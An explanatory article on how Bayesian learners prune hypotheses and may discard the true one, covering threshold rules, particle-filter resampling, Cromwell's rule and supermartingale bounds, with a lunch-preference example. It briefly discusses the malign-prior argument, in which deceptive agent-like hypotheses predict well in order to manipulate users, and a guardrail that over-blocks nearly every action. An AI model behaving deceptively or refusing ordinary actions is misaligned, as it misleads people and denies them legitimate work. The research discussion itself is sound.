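# When pruning unlikely hypotheses makes a learning agent discard the true one

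## How a learning agent weighs hypotheses and why it drops some

In Bayesian learning, the learner assigns a probability to each of several rival hypotheses and shifts probability toward the ones that predicted the data best. The learner can be a statistician comparing candidate models, a robot working out how its owner wants a cup carried, or a software agent that plans its own actions. The lists of hypotheses get long, so many learners prune them by removing hypotheses whose probability has become very small. Pruning usually saves a lot of work and does little harm, but occasionally the learner removes the correct hypothesis and is left with only false ones.

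A hypothesis, in this setting, is a candidate account of the world, or of what a person values, that gives a probability to each possible observation. Its prior is its probability before the evidence comes in, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. What links the two is the likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observations the agent went on to make. Bayes' rule does the linking:

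posterior of *h* = (prior of *h* × likelihood of *h*) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses on the list)

### Salad or cake

For example, an assistant program might watch a user choose between salad and cake at lunch and try to infer what the user values. It starts with two hypotheses, "health" and "taste", each with a prior of 0.5. The user would choose salad 80% of the time under "health" and 30% of the time under "taste".

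The user picks salad, salad, cake, salad. Under "health", that sequence has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.102. Under "taste", it has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.019. The priors are equal, so the posterior of "health" is 0.102 ÷ (0.102 + 0.019), or about 0.84. It rose to 0.73 and then 0.88 after the first two salads, fell to 0.67 after the cake, and rose to 0.84 after the last salad.

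The calculation is easier with odds. The odds of "health" against "taste" are the ratio of their probabilities, and each salad multiplies them by 8/3, while each cake multiplies them by 2/7. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a salad adds 0.98 to the log-odds of "health" and a cake subtracts 1.25. If the user follows the 80% rule, the average change per lunch is 0.8 × 0.98 − 0.2 × 1.25, or about 0.53. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to log-odds of 4.6, so the assistant should need about nine lunches to reach them.

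"About nine" is an average, and single runs vary widely around it. Seven salads and two cakes give odds of 78 to 1, but six salads and three cakes, which is not an unusual result for such a user, give only about 8 to 1.

The 0.53 is the KL divergence of "taste" from the true source of the data, which is the average log-likelihood per observation that the hypothesis loses relative to that source. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that when observations are independent draws from the true source, the log-odds of the truth against any rival rise on average by the rival's KL divergence per observation. It therefore takes many observations for a rival that predicts almost the same things as the truth to become much less probable than the truth.

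### Where the 80% comes from

A world model predicts observations directly. In Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, for example, a world model uses the history so far and the agent's next action to assign probabilities to what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. A value hypothesis predicts observations only when combined with a human model, which is an assumption about how a person with given values acts, including the errors they make. Without a human model, the hypothesis that someone cares about health predicts nothing about what they will eat for lunch.

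The usual model of human choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which people pick the better option more often the larger its advantage, and a single number, β, sets how reliably they do so. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a fixed β as standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its outputs. If salad is worth one unit more than cake to a health-minded user, a β of about 1.39 means the user picks salad 80% of the time. Doubling β raises that to 94%. At β = 0, every user picks at random, so the assistant can't learn what they value from any number of lunch choices.

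The same choices can support opposite conclusions about a person's values, depending on how the learner models human behavior. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an agent that ends up at a donut store on two trips out of three and at a vegetarian cafe on the other. One model allowed for temptation, so that a person might set out for the cafe but give in when passing the donuts. The posterior probability that the agent preferred the cafe was 0.59 under this model. Under a model without that kind of inconsistency, the inference was that the agent preferred donuts and the cafe trip was noise.

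For now, the assistant's model of the human is correct, so a health-minded user does choose salad 80% of the time. Inference can work very well under these favourable conditions. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a Bayesian treatment of social preferences, concludes that an observer can recover the values behind a choice in fine detail and with well-calibrated uncertainty.

### Forms of pruning

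The simplest pruning rule removes any hypothesis whose posterior falls below a fixed threshold, such as 1%. "Taste" reaches that threshold when the odds against it are 99 to 1. The rule works for a short list of hypotheses, but with a million hypotheses of equal prior, it would delete all of them before the first observation.

A threshold relative to the leading hypothesis avoids this, since the leader is always kept. The classic statistical example is Occam's window, which Madigan and Raftery proposed in *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models* (1991) for models of the dependencies among many variables. They find the model with the highest posterior and discard every model whose posterior is more than C times smaller. Then, applying Occam's razor, they discard any model that contains a simpler one with a higher posterior. They used C = 20, by analogy with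 the 5% significance level, and mentioned other suggestions ranging from 10 to 1,000, with 1,000 suggested for forensic evidence in criminal cases. Later users of the method chose a looser cutoff that kept models further behind the leader, according to *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window* (2014).

Madigan and Raftery argued that scientists discard theories that predict far worse than the competition, so the discredited models never belonged in the average. In their view, the answer without them is exact rather than a shortcut. They acknowledged that the discarded models may together hold a large share of the posterior. If one model has a probability of 10% and two hundred others have 0.45% each, a window with C = 20 excludes all two hundred, which together hold 90%. If those probabilities are accurate, the true model is nine times as likely to be among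 the discarded models as in the window.

Two more recent rules take combined probability into account. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) rank hypotheses from highest to lowest posterior probability and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. Cohen and Hutter keep hypotheses from the top of a similar ranking until those kept cover a chosen share of the posterior, such as 95%, and ignore the rest. The agent then acts on the remaining hypotheses, called the plausible set.

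These rules can disagree about the same evidence. Suppose a user's first three choices are all cake, which happens about once in 125 times for someone who follows the 80% rule. "Health" then has a posterior of 0.023, or odds of roughly 43 to 1 against. A 1% threshold keeps "health", but Occam's window with C = 20 drops it. The 95% rule also drops it, because "taste" alone has more than 95% of the posterior probability.

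Another approach fixes the number of hypotheses the agent keeps. At the extreme, it keeps only the most probable one, and one cake at the first lunch would be enough to make it discard "health". Milder versions are common in current machine learning, though the limit often comes from how the computation is done and nobody thinks of it as pruning. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), which is about scoring intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, replaces a continuous space of reward hypotheses with a finite number M of them. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu have a robot learn from demonstrations how much a person cares about each feature of a task, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a laptop. They approximate the posterior with M samples. A hypothesis in a region of very low posterior will probably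 not be among the samples, which has the same effect on the robot's next question as removing it.

The harshest rule removes a hypothesis after one contradicting answer. This makes sense when every hypothesis predicts with certainty, but it fails with people because their behaviour varies. Cohen and colleagues note that randomness makes this style of learning impossible. "Health" allows for cake 20% of the time, so no single slice contradicts it. An assistant that rounded the 80% up to "always" would drop "health" at the first slice, and a user who follows the 80% rule has a 59% chance of eating cake at least once in four lunches.

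### Why prune at all

A learning agent drops hypotheses mostly to save computation. Madigan and Raftery counted about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible models of one type with only ten variables, a number of variables they called small by the standards of expert systems. Faster computers have not removed the difficulty, since researchers now want to consider far more models. Fuchs (2026), in *Model Specification and Efficient Truth Convergence*, starts from the set of all possible joint distributions over the observed variables, which is often intractable, and proposes deliberately spreading a manageable number of hypotheses across it. Long lists also cause a statistical problem, because many poor models can together keep enough probability to blur the result until the data become enormous. *Bayesian Model Averaging of Chain Event Graphs for Robust Explanatory Modelling* (2022) gives this as its reason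 for using Occam's window as more than a computational convenience. Whether that leftover probability can safely be discarded depends on whether the true model is among those that hold it.

Cautious agents have a different reason to drop some hypotheses, which is that they could not act otherwise. Suppose the assistant may order lunch only if no hypothesis on its list predicts serious harm. If the list includes a one-in-a-million hypothesis on which any order is disastrous, the assistant will never order anything. Bengio and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation of a ten-armed slot machine that explodes when a payout exceeds a limit. Their guardrail blocked an arm if any hypothesis in the plausible set gave it too high a probability of explosion. When α was close to zero, the plausible set was large and the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little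 reward. When α was close to one, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. The experiment gives no reason to think that one setting of α suits every task.

The oddest reason to drop hypotheses arises when the list is so broad that some of them contain agents. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs higher priors. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) argues that some short programs simulate entire universes, that beings with goals would arise in some of these, and that such beings might predict Earth's data accurately in order to influence whoever relies on the predictions. People disagree about how worrying this is. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the idea more seriously than before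 but still has many reservations about whether it works.

Waiting for a hostile hypothesis to reach a low posterior is not much use, because it predicts well for as long as that serves its purpose. One commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a post about the imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues, suggested discarding unlikely hypotheses before the first observation. The proposal assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior of at least δ and that hostile hypotheses hold at most ε of the prior in total. The agent first drops every hypothesis with a prior below δ. It then trusts a prediction if the prediction's support exceeds that of the alternative by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the alternative. Otherwise it asks the user and removes every hypothesis that the answer contradicts. The number of questions grows with ε/δ. Someone replied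 that there was a significant probability of that ratio being 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the scheme hopeless in practice. The scheme also requires somebody to know δ, and if the guess is higher than the true hypothesis's prior, the agent discards the true hypothesis at the start.

### Whether the truth is on the list

A learning problem is realizable if the true hypothesis is on the agent's list with a prior above zero. A list is misspecified if none of its hypotheses is the true source of the data. Realizability is hard to achieve for value hypotheses because a single hypothesis has to combine the right values with the right human model. The lunch example is realizable by construction. Cohen and Hutter assume realizability, as do Bengio and colleagues, and under this assumption a low enough threshold is guaranteed to remove the true hypothesis only rarely. The assumption is much harder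 to justify outside such proofs, since Fuchs describes misspecification as prevalent in practice.

An agent can't tell from Bayes' rule alone whether its list of hypotheses includes the true one, because the posterior probabilities add up to one either way. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) warns that a posterior close to one means only that a model "seems less useless than the rest".

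Pruning can also turn a realizable problem into a misspecified one. If the assistant of a health-minded user drops "health" after those three cakes, "taste" has a posterior of exactly 1, and the assistant will start recommending cake with complete confidence. For this reason, Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* distinguishes between two errors. Keeping a false hypothesis can make a safety-minded AI more cautious than it needs to be, while missing a plausible one can make it confidently wrong about harm, which Bengio calls the really serious danger. A hypothesis may have a low posterior because it is false, because the observations were unlucky, or because it combines a true account of someone's values with a false account of how they behave, and a pruning threshold doesn't distinguish between these cases.

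## How a hypothesis reaches probability zero and cannot return

Once the assistant has dropped "health" to probability zero, it cannot recover that hypothesis, even if the user eats salad every day for a year. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's current probability by the likelihood of the new observation, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

A hypothesis with a probability of one in a million can still recover, unlike one at zero. Each salad multiplies the odds of "health" by 8/3 however low they are, so 15 salads in a row would raise them from a million to one against to better than even. If the user follows the 80% rule and so sometimes eats cake, the odds would return to even in about 26 lunches and reach 99 to 1 in favour about nine lunches later.

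### Cromwell's rule

Statisticians call the advice to avoid zero probabilities Cromwell's rule. In *The philosophy of statistics*, Lindley (2000) gives a first rule of probability, that a probability lies between 0 and 1 and that any statement has probability 1 given itself. Lindley adds that people sometimes strengthen this with Cromwell's rule, under which A has probability 1 given B only if A is a logical consequence of B. Because the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, it follows that A can have probability 0 given B only if B logically rules A out.

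The name "Cromwell's rule" comes from a letter that Oliver Cromwell wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650, asking its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The encyclopedia article *Cromwell's rule* quotes the letter and Lindley's remark that one should leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese, and that one in a million would be enough.

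Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes that a probability of 0 or 1 corresponds to infinite log-odds. In the lunch example, each lunch moves the log-odds of "health" by a finite amount, so no finite number of lunches can move them to infinity or back. If the assistant assigns "health" a probability of exactly zero, that zero didn't come from ordinary updating on noisy lunches.

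### Lists too long for the rule

Nobody can follow Cromwell's rule when there are uncountably many hypotheses. Suppose the assistant considers every salad rate between 0 and 1, instead of just 80% and 30%. At most ten rates can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. Every rate with a positive probability belongs to one of these finite groups, so one could number all such rates 1, 2, 3 and onwards. The rates between 0 and 1 are uncountable, which means they can't all be numbered this way, so nearly all of them must have probability zero.

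Giving every hypothesis on an infinite list the same probability makes that probability zero, even if the list can be numbered. Lindley considers an unknown positive integer about which someone claims complete ignorance. If every value has the same probability *c*, then any *n* of them together have probability *nc*. This can't exceed 1 however large *n* is, so *c* must be zero.

The usual way around this is to give probability to ranges. If the assistant spreads its prior evenly over salad rates from 0 to 1, a rate of exactly 0.8 has probability zero, but the range from 0.75 to 0.85 has probability 0.1, and observing more lunches can raise that probability. The zero on the single point does no harm, but the assistant can't recover from a zero on a whole range that includes the true rate.

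Philosophers use the term regularity for the principle that a rational agent gives probability zero only to what is impossible as far as that agent is concerned (Easwaran, 2014, *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*). David Lewis and Brian Skyrms both defended it in 1980, partly because of the multiplication problem. Lewis wrote that an agent who began with zeros in the wrong places "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". To handle uncountable cases, they proposed infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any positive real number.

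Easwaran rejects the stubbornness argument because it relies on defining the probability of A given B as the probability of A and B divided by the probability of B. Some other theories treat conditional probability as basic, and in those an agent who learns something that had probability zero can raise A from zero to any value. If nobody can ever learn such a thing, then holding A at zero despite weaker evidence is not stubborn. Infinitesimals have a similar limitation, since a hypothesis with an infinitesimal probability can become likely only through evidence that also had an infinitesimal probability. The debate continues in Thong (2025), *Not staying regular?*, which shows that four claims about rational confidence, including that it is measured in real numbers, can't all be true.

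But Easwaran's reply does not help the assistant. Even with "taste" at probability 1, the assistant expects salad at 30% of lunches, so the probability of seeing a salad is well above zero. The ordinary ratio formula for conditional probability therefore applies, and "health" stays at zero on Easwaran's account as it does on Lewis's. The same holds whenever the list of hypotheses is finite and the evidence is noisy in this way.

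### A prior of zero

The simplest way for a hypothesis to have probability zero is to be left off the agent's list. The assistant has no hypothesis that the user picks the cheapest option, so it will explain a thrifty user's lunches by some mixture of health and taste for as long as it runs.

Sometimes a hypothesis has probability zero because the language in which hypotheses are written cannot express it. In the game Zendo, players build scenes out of coloured blocks, find out whether each scene obeys a hidden rule, and try to work out the rule. A formal language that earlier researchers designed for Zendo rules cannot express "the majority of blocks is red". A learner limited to this language gives the rule a prior of zero, and building more scenes cannot raise its probability. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) tested the rule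 on people and on a program that wrote its hypotheses in English, and both learned it 30% to 40% of the time. A learner can add a hypothesis that was not listed at the start, but it needs a method beyond Bayes' rule to do so.

### One observation that a hypothesis called impossible

If a hypothesis gives an observation zero probability and that observation occurs, the hypothesis's own probability drops to zero. For example, an assistant that rounds 80% up to "always" rules out the "health" hypothesis after the first slice of cake. The same can happen to a robot that learns from human judgments without allowing for mistakes.

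In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study robots that learn a reward function, a formula that scores how good a motion is. A person watches pairs of motions and labels the better one in each pair. The algorithm begins with every reward function its neural network can represent. After each batch of labels, typically ten, it permanently discards every function that disagrees with any of them.

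If all the labels are correct, the true reward function survives every batch. Their Lemma 5.1 shows that a single false label removes it from the current set and every later one. This follows almost immediately from the definition of a false label, which is one that the true reward function disagrees with. Any functions that survive agree with the person's mistake.

This matters even when mistakes are rare. If a person has a 1% chance of getting each label wrong, independently of the others, there is a 63% chance of at least one false label among the first hundred.

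The remedy is to set in advance the largest share of labels in a batch that might be false. With ten labels and an allowance of 20%, the algorithm keeps any function that agrees with at least eight. The true reward function disagrees only with the false labels, so the algorithm keeps it if no more than two are false. Lemma 5.2 states the general case.

Xie and colleagues word the lemma as holding regardless of false labels, but it requires that the share of false labels stay within the stated allowance in every batch, not just on average. If a person makes independent mistakes at a rate of 20%, about 32% of batches of ten will contain three or more false labels, which exceeds an allowance of 20%. The true reward function then has only a 2% chance of surviving ten batches. Raising the allowance to 50% increases that chance to about 94%, but the algorithm then learns very little from each batch.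 A reward function that has a 50% chance of agreeing with each label would pass 62% of batches, compared with about 5% under an allowance of 20% and 0.1% with no allowance.

The experiments used simulated humans. A program ranked pairs of motions by the true reward, and the researchers flipped a random selection of its labels in each batch. They ran every condition five times. The baseline was a learner built on the reward-learning part of PEBBLE, an earlier method for learning from comparisons. These are the average scores on three simulated control tasks, where higher is better:

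| Task | Baseline, 0% false | Baseline, 30% false | Cutting with allowance, 0% false | Cutting with allowance, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 143.3 | 42.8 | 137.8 | 111.3 |
| Two-legged walking | 444.4 | 277.0 | 459.4 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up | 107.0 | 69.3 | 134.7 | 106.5 |

With 30% of labels false, the baseline lost between 35% and 70% of its score, and the cutting method lost between 9% and 21%. The researchers set the allowance to the actual share of false labels, which nobody would know if the labels came from a real person. The baseline learns by fitting networks to the labels rather than by deleting reward functions, so its losses do not measure the damage in Lemma 5.1.

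A separate experiment is more relevant to the lemma because it changed only the allowance. On the walking task, with 20% of labels false, the researchers ran their own method with allowances of 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Performance dropped significantly at 0%, where one disagreement deletes a function, while an allowance of 30% did little harm. They published this result only as learning curves for this one task.

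A softer fix is to give the likelihood a minimum above zero. In *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026), a language model writes hypotheses in plain English. In classification tasks, a hypothesis gets a likelihood of 0.95 for each correct prediction and 0.05 for each wrong one. A wrong prediction therefore makes a hypothesis 19 times less probable relative to a rival that was right, but doesn't reduce its probability to zero.

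Allowing for error makes a learner less accurate when the data contain no errors. The rules in Zendo are exact, and in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* the version of the program that treated them as exact averaged 6.55 out of 8 on the test scenes. The version that allowed for noise averaged 5.35, close to the human average of 5.26. On a second task, working out which objects set off a machine, the exact version fully solved 35% of problems and the noisy version 15%. Assuming noise is surely safer when learning what people want, but a designer might be tempted to use hard rules because they did so much better on these tasks.

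### Deletion at a threshold

Updating alone would leave an unlikely hypothesis with a small probability, but a threshold sets that probability to zero. After three cakes, "health" has a posterior of 0.023, and if the user went back to the 80% rule, about seven more lunches would bring it to even odds. Occam's window with C = 20 replaces the 0.023 with 0, and after the same seven lunches the posterior would still be 0.

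Deletion also makes the order of the evidence matter, which it doesn't in ordinary Bayesian updating. Without pruning, a week of four salads and three cakes leaves "health" with a probability of 0.54, whatever the order of the meals. With Occam's window applied after every lunch, the result depends on that order. If the cakes come first, the odds against "health" reach 43 to 1 on the third day, and the assistant drops it and becomes certain of "taste". If the salads come first, the odds against "taste" reach 51 to 1 on the fourth day, and the assistant drops it and becomes certain of "health".

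A lower threshold makes such accidents rarer, and one can calculate how low it needs to be if the truth is on the list.

### Loss in sampling

Agents that can't track every hypothesis often track a sample of them. A particle filter keeps a fixed number of particles, each a copy of some hypothesis, and uses a hypothesis's share of the particles to approximate its posterior probability. *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing* (2026) uses a particle filter to model how readers parse ambiguous sentences, and describes a cycle of three steps. The program reweights each particle by how well it predicted the latest observation. It then resamples by drawing a new set of particles from the old one, with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Finally, it makes all the weights equal again.

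Hypotheses disappear at the resampling step. A single draw misses a hypothesis of weight 0.01 with probability 0.99, so 100 independent draws all miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. "Health", at 0.023 after the three cakes, would get no copy about 10% of the time. No threshold determines which hypotheses are lost, and two runs on identical data can lose different ones.

A hypothesis can also disappear when the evidence has no bearing on it. Suppose the canteen stops selling cake for several months, so every hypothesis predicts salad with certainty. The true hypothesis holds 10% of the particles, and the program resamples after every lunch with independent draws. The hypothesis's share drifts by chance until it has all of the particles or none. Each resampling leaves the expected share unchanged, so the average over many runs must stay at 10%. The hypothesis therefore ends up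 with all of the particles in 10% of runs and none in the other 90%. With 100 particles, reaching either outcome takes about 65 resamplings on average. Exact updating would have left the posterior at 10% throughout.

In population genetics, the same process makes a neutral gene spread or die out by chance. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) proves that, as the number of particles grows, the family tree of a small group approaches the Kingman coalescent, a standard model of ancestry in genetics.

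Resampling less often slows the loss, but then a few particles end up with nearly all the weight. *Asymptotic genealogies* notes that without resampling, the error of the estimates usually grows exponentially over time. Drawing more evenly is another partial fix. *Bayesian data assimilation to support informed decision-making in individualised chemotherapy* (2019) uses residual resampling, which guarantees a copy to any particle with a weight of at least 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of particles. With 100 particles, that would protect one with weight 0.01 but not one with weight 0.005.

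The danger is greatest for quantities that don't change. *Statistical modelling of individual animal movement* (2016) explains that when particles represent an animal's position, the movement model scatters them at every step, which restores variety. Fixed parameters aren't scattered, so each resampling leaves fewer distinct values. If the assistant assumes that a user's values are stable, its hypotheses about those values are fixed parameters.

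### Rejuvenation

The standard repair is rejuvenation, which alters the particles after resampling so that they aren't all copies of each other. The chemotherapy system shifts each particle's parameters by a small random amount. This restores variety near the surviving values, but moving from a salad rate of 30% to one of 80% would take a great many such shifts.

A more ambitious method is resample-move. *Evolving beyond collapse* (2026), a paper on estimating snow and ice conditions, traces it to Gilks and Berzuini in 2001. After resampling, the program proposes a change to each particle and accepts or rejects it based on how well the old and new versions fit the data. In the simplest form, it always accepts an improvement and accepts a worse version with probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old.

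Suppose all the assistant's particles are on "taste" after the three cakes, and the program proposes moving one of them to "health". It accepts the move with probability 0.023. If the next ten lunches are eight salads and two cakes, the full record favours "health" by almost 5 to 1, and the program always accepts the same proposal. So rejuvenation can bring a hypothesis back from zero if the program has stored the old observations and can propose changes that reach the missing hypothesis.

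Some programs rejuvenate only when they detect a problem. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), the particles are guesses about the hidden state of an environment. The program rejuvenates them when their total weight after an observation falls below a set level, which means that too few of them explain it. A set of wrong particles that still explains each observation fairly well would not trigger rejuvenation.

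### Short lists written by language models

Since 2024, several research groups have used language models to propose the hypotheses, which makes the lists very short. The Zendo program keeps a small pool of rules written in English. After each experiment, it uses GPT-4 Turbo to revise the rules that fit the data worst, leaves the best ones unchanged, and then resamples. It scored 6.55, compared with 6.18 for a method that generated and refined rules in one batch and 4.60 for a language model playing the game directly. The paper compares the program to normal science, in which researchers adjust an existing theory piece by piece, and says it doesn't model a paradigm shift, which would need a deep reanalysis of past data.

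*Language and Experience* (2025) works with 20 candidate theories and uses what other people have said about the task to guide both the starting set and the rejuvenation proposals. Good advice could presumably lead such a system straight to a theory it would otherwise have missed.

Zhang and colleagues keep ten hypotheses, improving on an earlier method that kept only one. The earlier method accepted every revision the language model suggested, so one bad revision could permanently overwrite a good hypothesis. On the task of detecting whether a sequence of numbers contains a zero, its accuracy ranged from 32% to 100% across single runs. On a harder task, where the label depends on whether the digits add up to an even number, ten weighted hypotheses with resampling reached 100% in all three runs. An equal-weight vote among five independent single-hypothesis runs reached 67.2%, because the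 runs with the wrong rule outvoted those with the right one.

A second version of their method tests each proposed revision against the current hypothesis instead of resampling, and usually rejects the revision if it does worse. When the researchers removed that test, accuracy on the even-sum task fell from 97.2% to 75.0%. With the test in place, they also varied the number of hypotheses. Accuracy rose from 64% with one to 85% with five, then fell to 76% with ten. They attribute the drop to mild particle degeneracy. This interpretation seems a bit strong, since the drop was within one standard deviation and this version never resamples.

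All of these tests used games or small synthetic problems with a known answer. With ten or twenty hypotheses, most of the pruning happens when the language model proposes the initial set, because any hypothesis it leaves out effectively has a prior of zero.

### Floors and archives

Deleting a hypothesis takes little compute, and the agent never has to evaluate it again. A designer who wants the agent to be able to reconsider the hypothesis later has two obvious alternatives.

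One remedy is to keep every hypothesis above a minimum probability. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share rule does this by redistributing a little probability after each update. It was designed for prediction problems in which the best predictor changes over time. In the lunch example, the rule might move 1% of each hypothesis's probability to the other after every meal. The probability of "health" could then never fall below 1%, and if the user followed the 80% rule, it would return to 50% within about nine lunches.

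With this floor, the assistant can never be more than 99% sure of anything, even after years of consistent lunches, because the rule amounts to assuming a 1% chance at each meal that the user's values have changed. A floor also interferes with cautious agents that refuse to act while any hypothesis predicts disaster, because it never lets them rule that hypothesis out.

Floors don't save any computation either, since the agent has to score every hypothesis after every observation. The floors must also add up to less than one, so a list of a million hypotheses needs a floor below one in a million. With long lists, the obstacle is scoring rather than recovery time, which grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. For the 4.2 × 10¹⁸ models that Madigan and Raftery counted, a hypothesis at the highest possible floor could return to even odds against a single leading rival in about 80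 lunches, if it gained on that rival as fast as "health" gains on "taste". However, scoring that many models after each lunch is infeasible.

The likelihood floor that Zhang and colleagues use is weaker than a floor on the posterior. It stops one wrong prediction from removing a hypothesis. But if a hypothesis made ten wrong predictions where a competing hypothesis was right, it would still be trillions of times less probable than its competitor, and resampling would almost certainly remove it.

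The other alternative is to archive improbable hypotheses. The agent takes them off the working list but saves them, along with their scores and the observations made since, and rescores them from time to time. If the assistant had archived "health" after the three cakes and rescored it after ten more lunches, eight of them salads, it would have given "health" a posterior of 0.83. Between checks, an archived hypothesis uses only storage.

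An archived hypothesis also has no influence between checks. For those ten lunches, the assistant would have acted as though "taste" were certain and recommended cake. Checking more often shortens the delay but brings back the computation that pruning avoided, because each full check runs every archived hypothesis over every observation since it was last scored.

An agent that discards old data can also miss evidence for an archived hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues' resampling version scores its hypotheses on only the 40 most recent data points to reduce computation, though the method still takes about 15 times as long as a single-hypothesis run. If an agent checked its archived hypotheses in the same way, it would miss some evidence whenever more than 40 observations arrived between checks. If the missed observations were the ones that favoured an archived hypothesis, the agent would leave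 it in the archive.

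## How safe pruning is when the truth is on the list

If the true hypothesis is on the agent's list, a low enough threshold will almost never remove it. The chance that the truth's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is provably at most δ. "Health" has a prior of 0.5, so a threshold of 1% is 0.02 times its prior. If the user does care about health, the assistant has at most a 2% chance of ever dropping that hypothesis, however many lunches it watches.

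### Why the truth rarely falls far

Each observation multiplies a rival's odds against the truth by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability the rival gave to that observation divided by the probability the truth gave to it. For "taste" against "health", the ratio is 0.3/0.8 for a salad and 0.7/0.2 for a cake. A health-minded user picks salad 80% of the time, so the average ratio is

0.8 × 0.3/0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7/0.2 = 0.3 + 0.7 = 1

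The truth's probabilities cancel, leaving the rival's, which add up to 1. The same cancellation works for any rival. The average falls below 1 only if the rival assigns some probability to an observation that is impossible under the truth. For example, if "taste" assigned a 10% probability to soup, which a health-minded user never orders, the average would be 0.9.

So the odds against the truth don't rise on average. In most runs they shrink towards zero, but in a few runs with a lot of early cake they rise high enough to keep the average constant. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves this for posterior odds in three lines of algebra.

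The inverse of the truth's posterior is 1 plus the combined odds of all its rivals, so it doesn't rise on average either. For "health" it starts at 1/0.5, or 2. A salad at the first lunch lowers it to 1.375, and a cake raises it to 4.5. Its expected value after that lunch is 0.8 × 1.375 + 0.2 × 4.5, which is still 2. This makes it a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one, whatever has happened so far. Bengio and colleagues compare a supermartingale to the price of a stock that nobody could expect to profit from holding.

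The comparison also explains the last step, an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. Suppose someone buys the stock at 2 and plans to sell if it ever reaches 100. The price can't go below zero, so if the chance of reaching 100 were more than 2%, the average proceeds would be more than 2 and the buyer could expect a profit. The chance is therefore at most 2%. An inverse posterior of 100 is a posterior of 1%, which gives the figure for "health". Proposition 4.2 of Bengio and colleagues is the general statement, with δ in place of 2%.

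A slightly different calculation halves the bound for the lunch example. *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie, 2021) reworks a 1963 result by D. Kerridge. Under that result, the chance that the truth's posterior ever falls below *p* is at most *p*/(1 − *p*) times the prior odds against the truth. With *p* at 1% and even prior odds, the bound is 1/99, or about 1%.

The actual chance is even lower, about 0.55%. Ville's inequality is exact only when the odds land on the limit, and here they jump past it. A fourth cake in a row, for example, takes the odds against "health" from 43 to 1 to 150 to 1. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) says this overshoot is often a second-order effect, but it matters here because a single cake multiplies the odds by 3.5. If a million health-minded people used the assistant, it would still permanently misjudge about 5,500 of them.

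### Checking after every observation

An agent that prunes as it learns checks its hypotheses repeatedly, which makes many statistical tests unreliable. Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, reproduce a standard calculation for an experimenter who tests a true hypothesis at the 5% level after each batch of data and stops at the first rejection. The chance of a false rejection is 5% with one test, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

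Ville's inequality applies to every moment at once, so checking more often doesn't weaken it. In a 1963 paper quoted by Sanborn and Hills, the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage wrote that someone trying to reduce the posterior probability of a true hypothesis to 0.01 would fail 99 times out of 100, "no matter how many data you, or your children after you, may collect".

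The bound also holds when deletion is permanent. We can compare the assistant with a second one that sees the same lunches but never prunes. Whenever the first assistant deletes a false hypothesis, that hypothesis's probability passes to the remaining ones, so the truth's posterior can only go up. While the truth is on the first assistant's list, its posterior there is therefore at least as high as on the second assistant's full list. If the posterior on the full list never falls below the threshold, the first assistant never deletes the truth.

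Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, reach the same conclusion for what they call the running intersection, the set of hypotheses that have passed every check so far. If the true hypothesis has at least a 95% chance of passing every check, it has at least that chance of still being in the set at the end.

### Setting the threshold

This guarantee requires a threshold proportional to the truth's prior. To keep the risk of discarding the truth at or below δ, an agent should prune a hypothesis only when its probability falls below δ times that prior. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and a 1% risk, the threshold is 0.01/1,024, or about one in 100,000.

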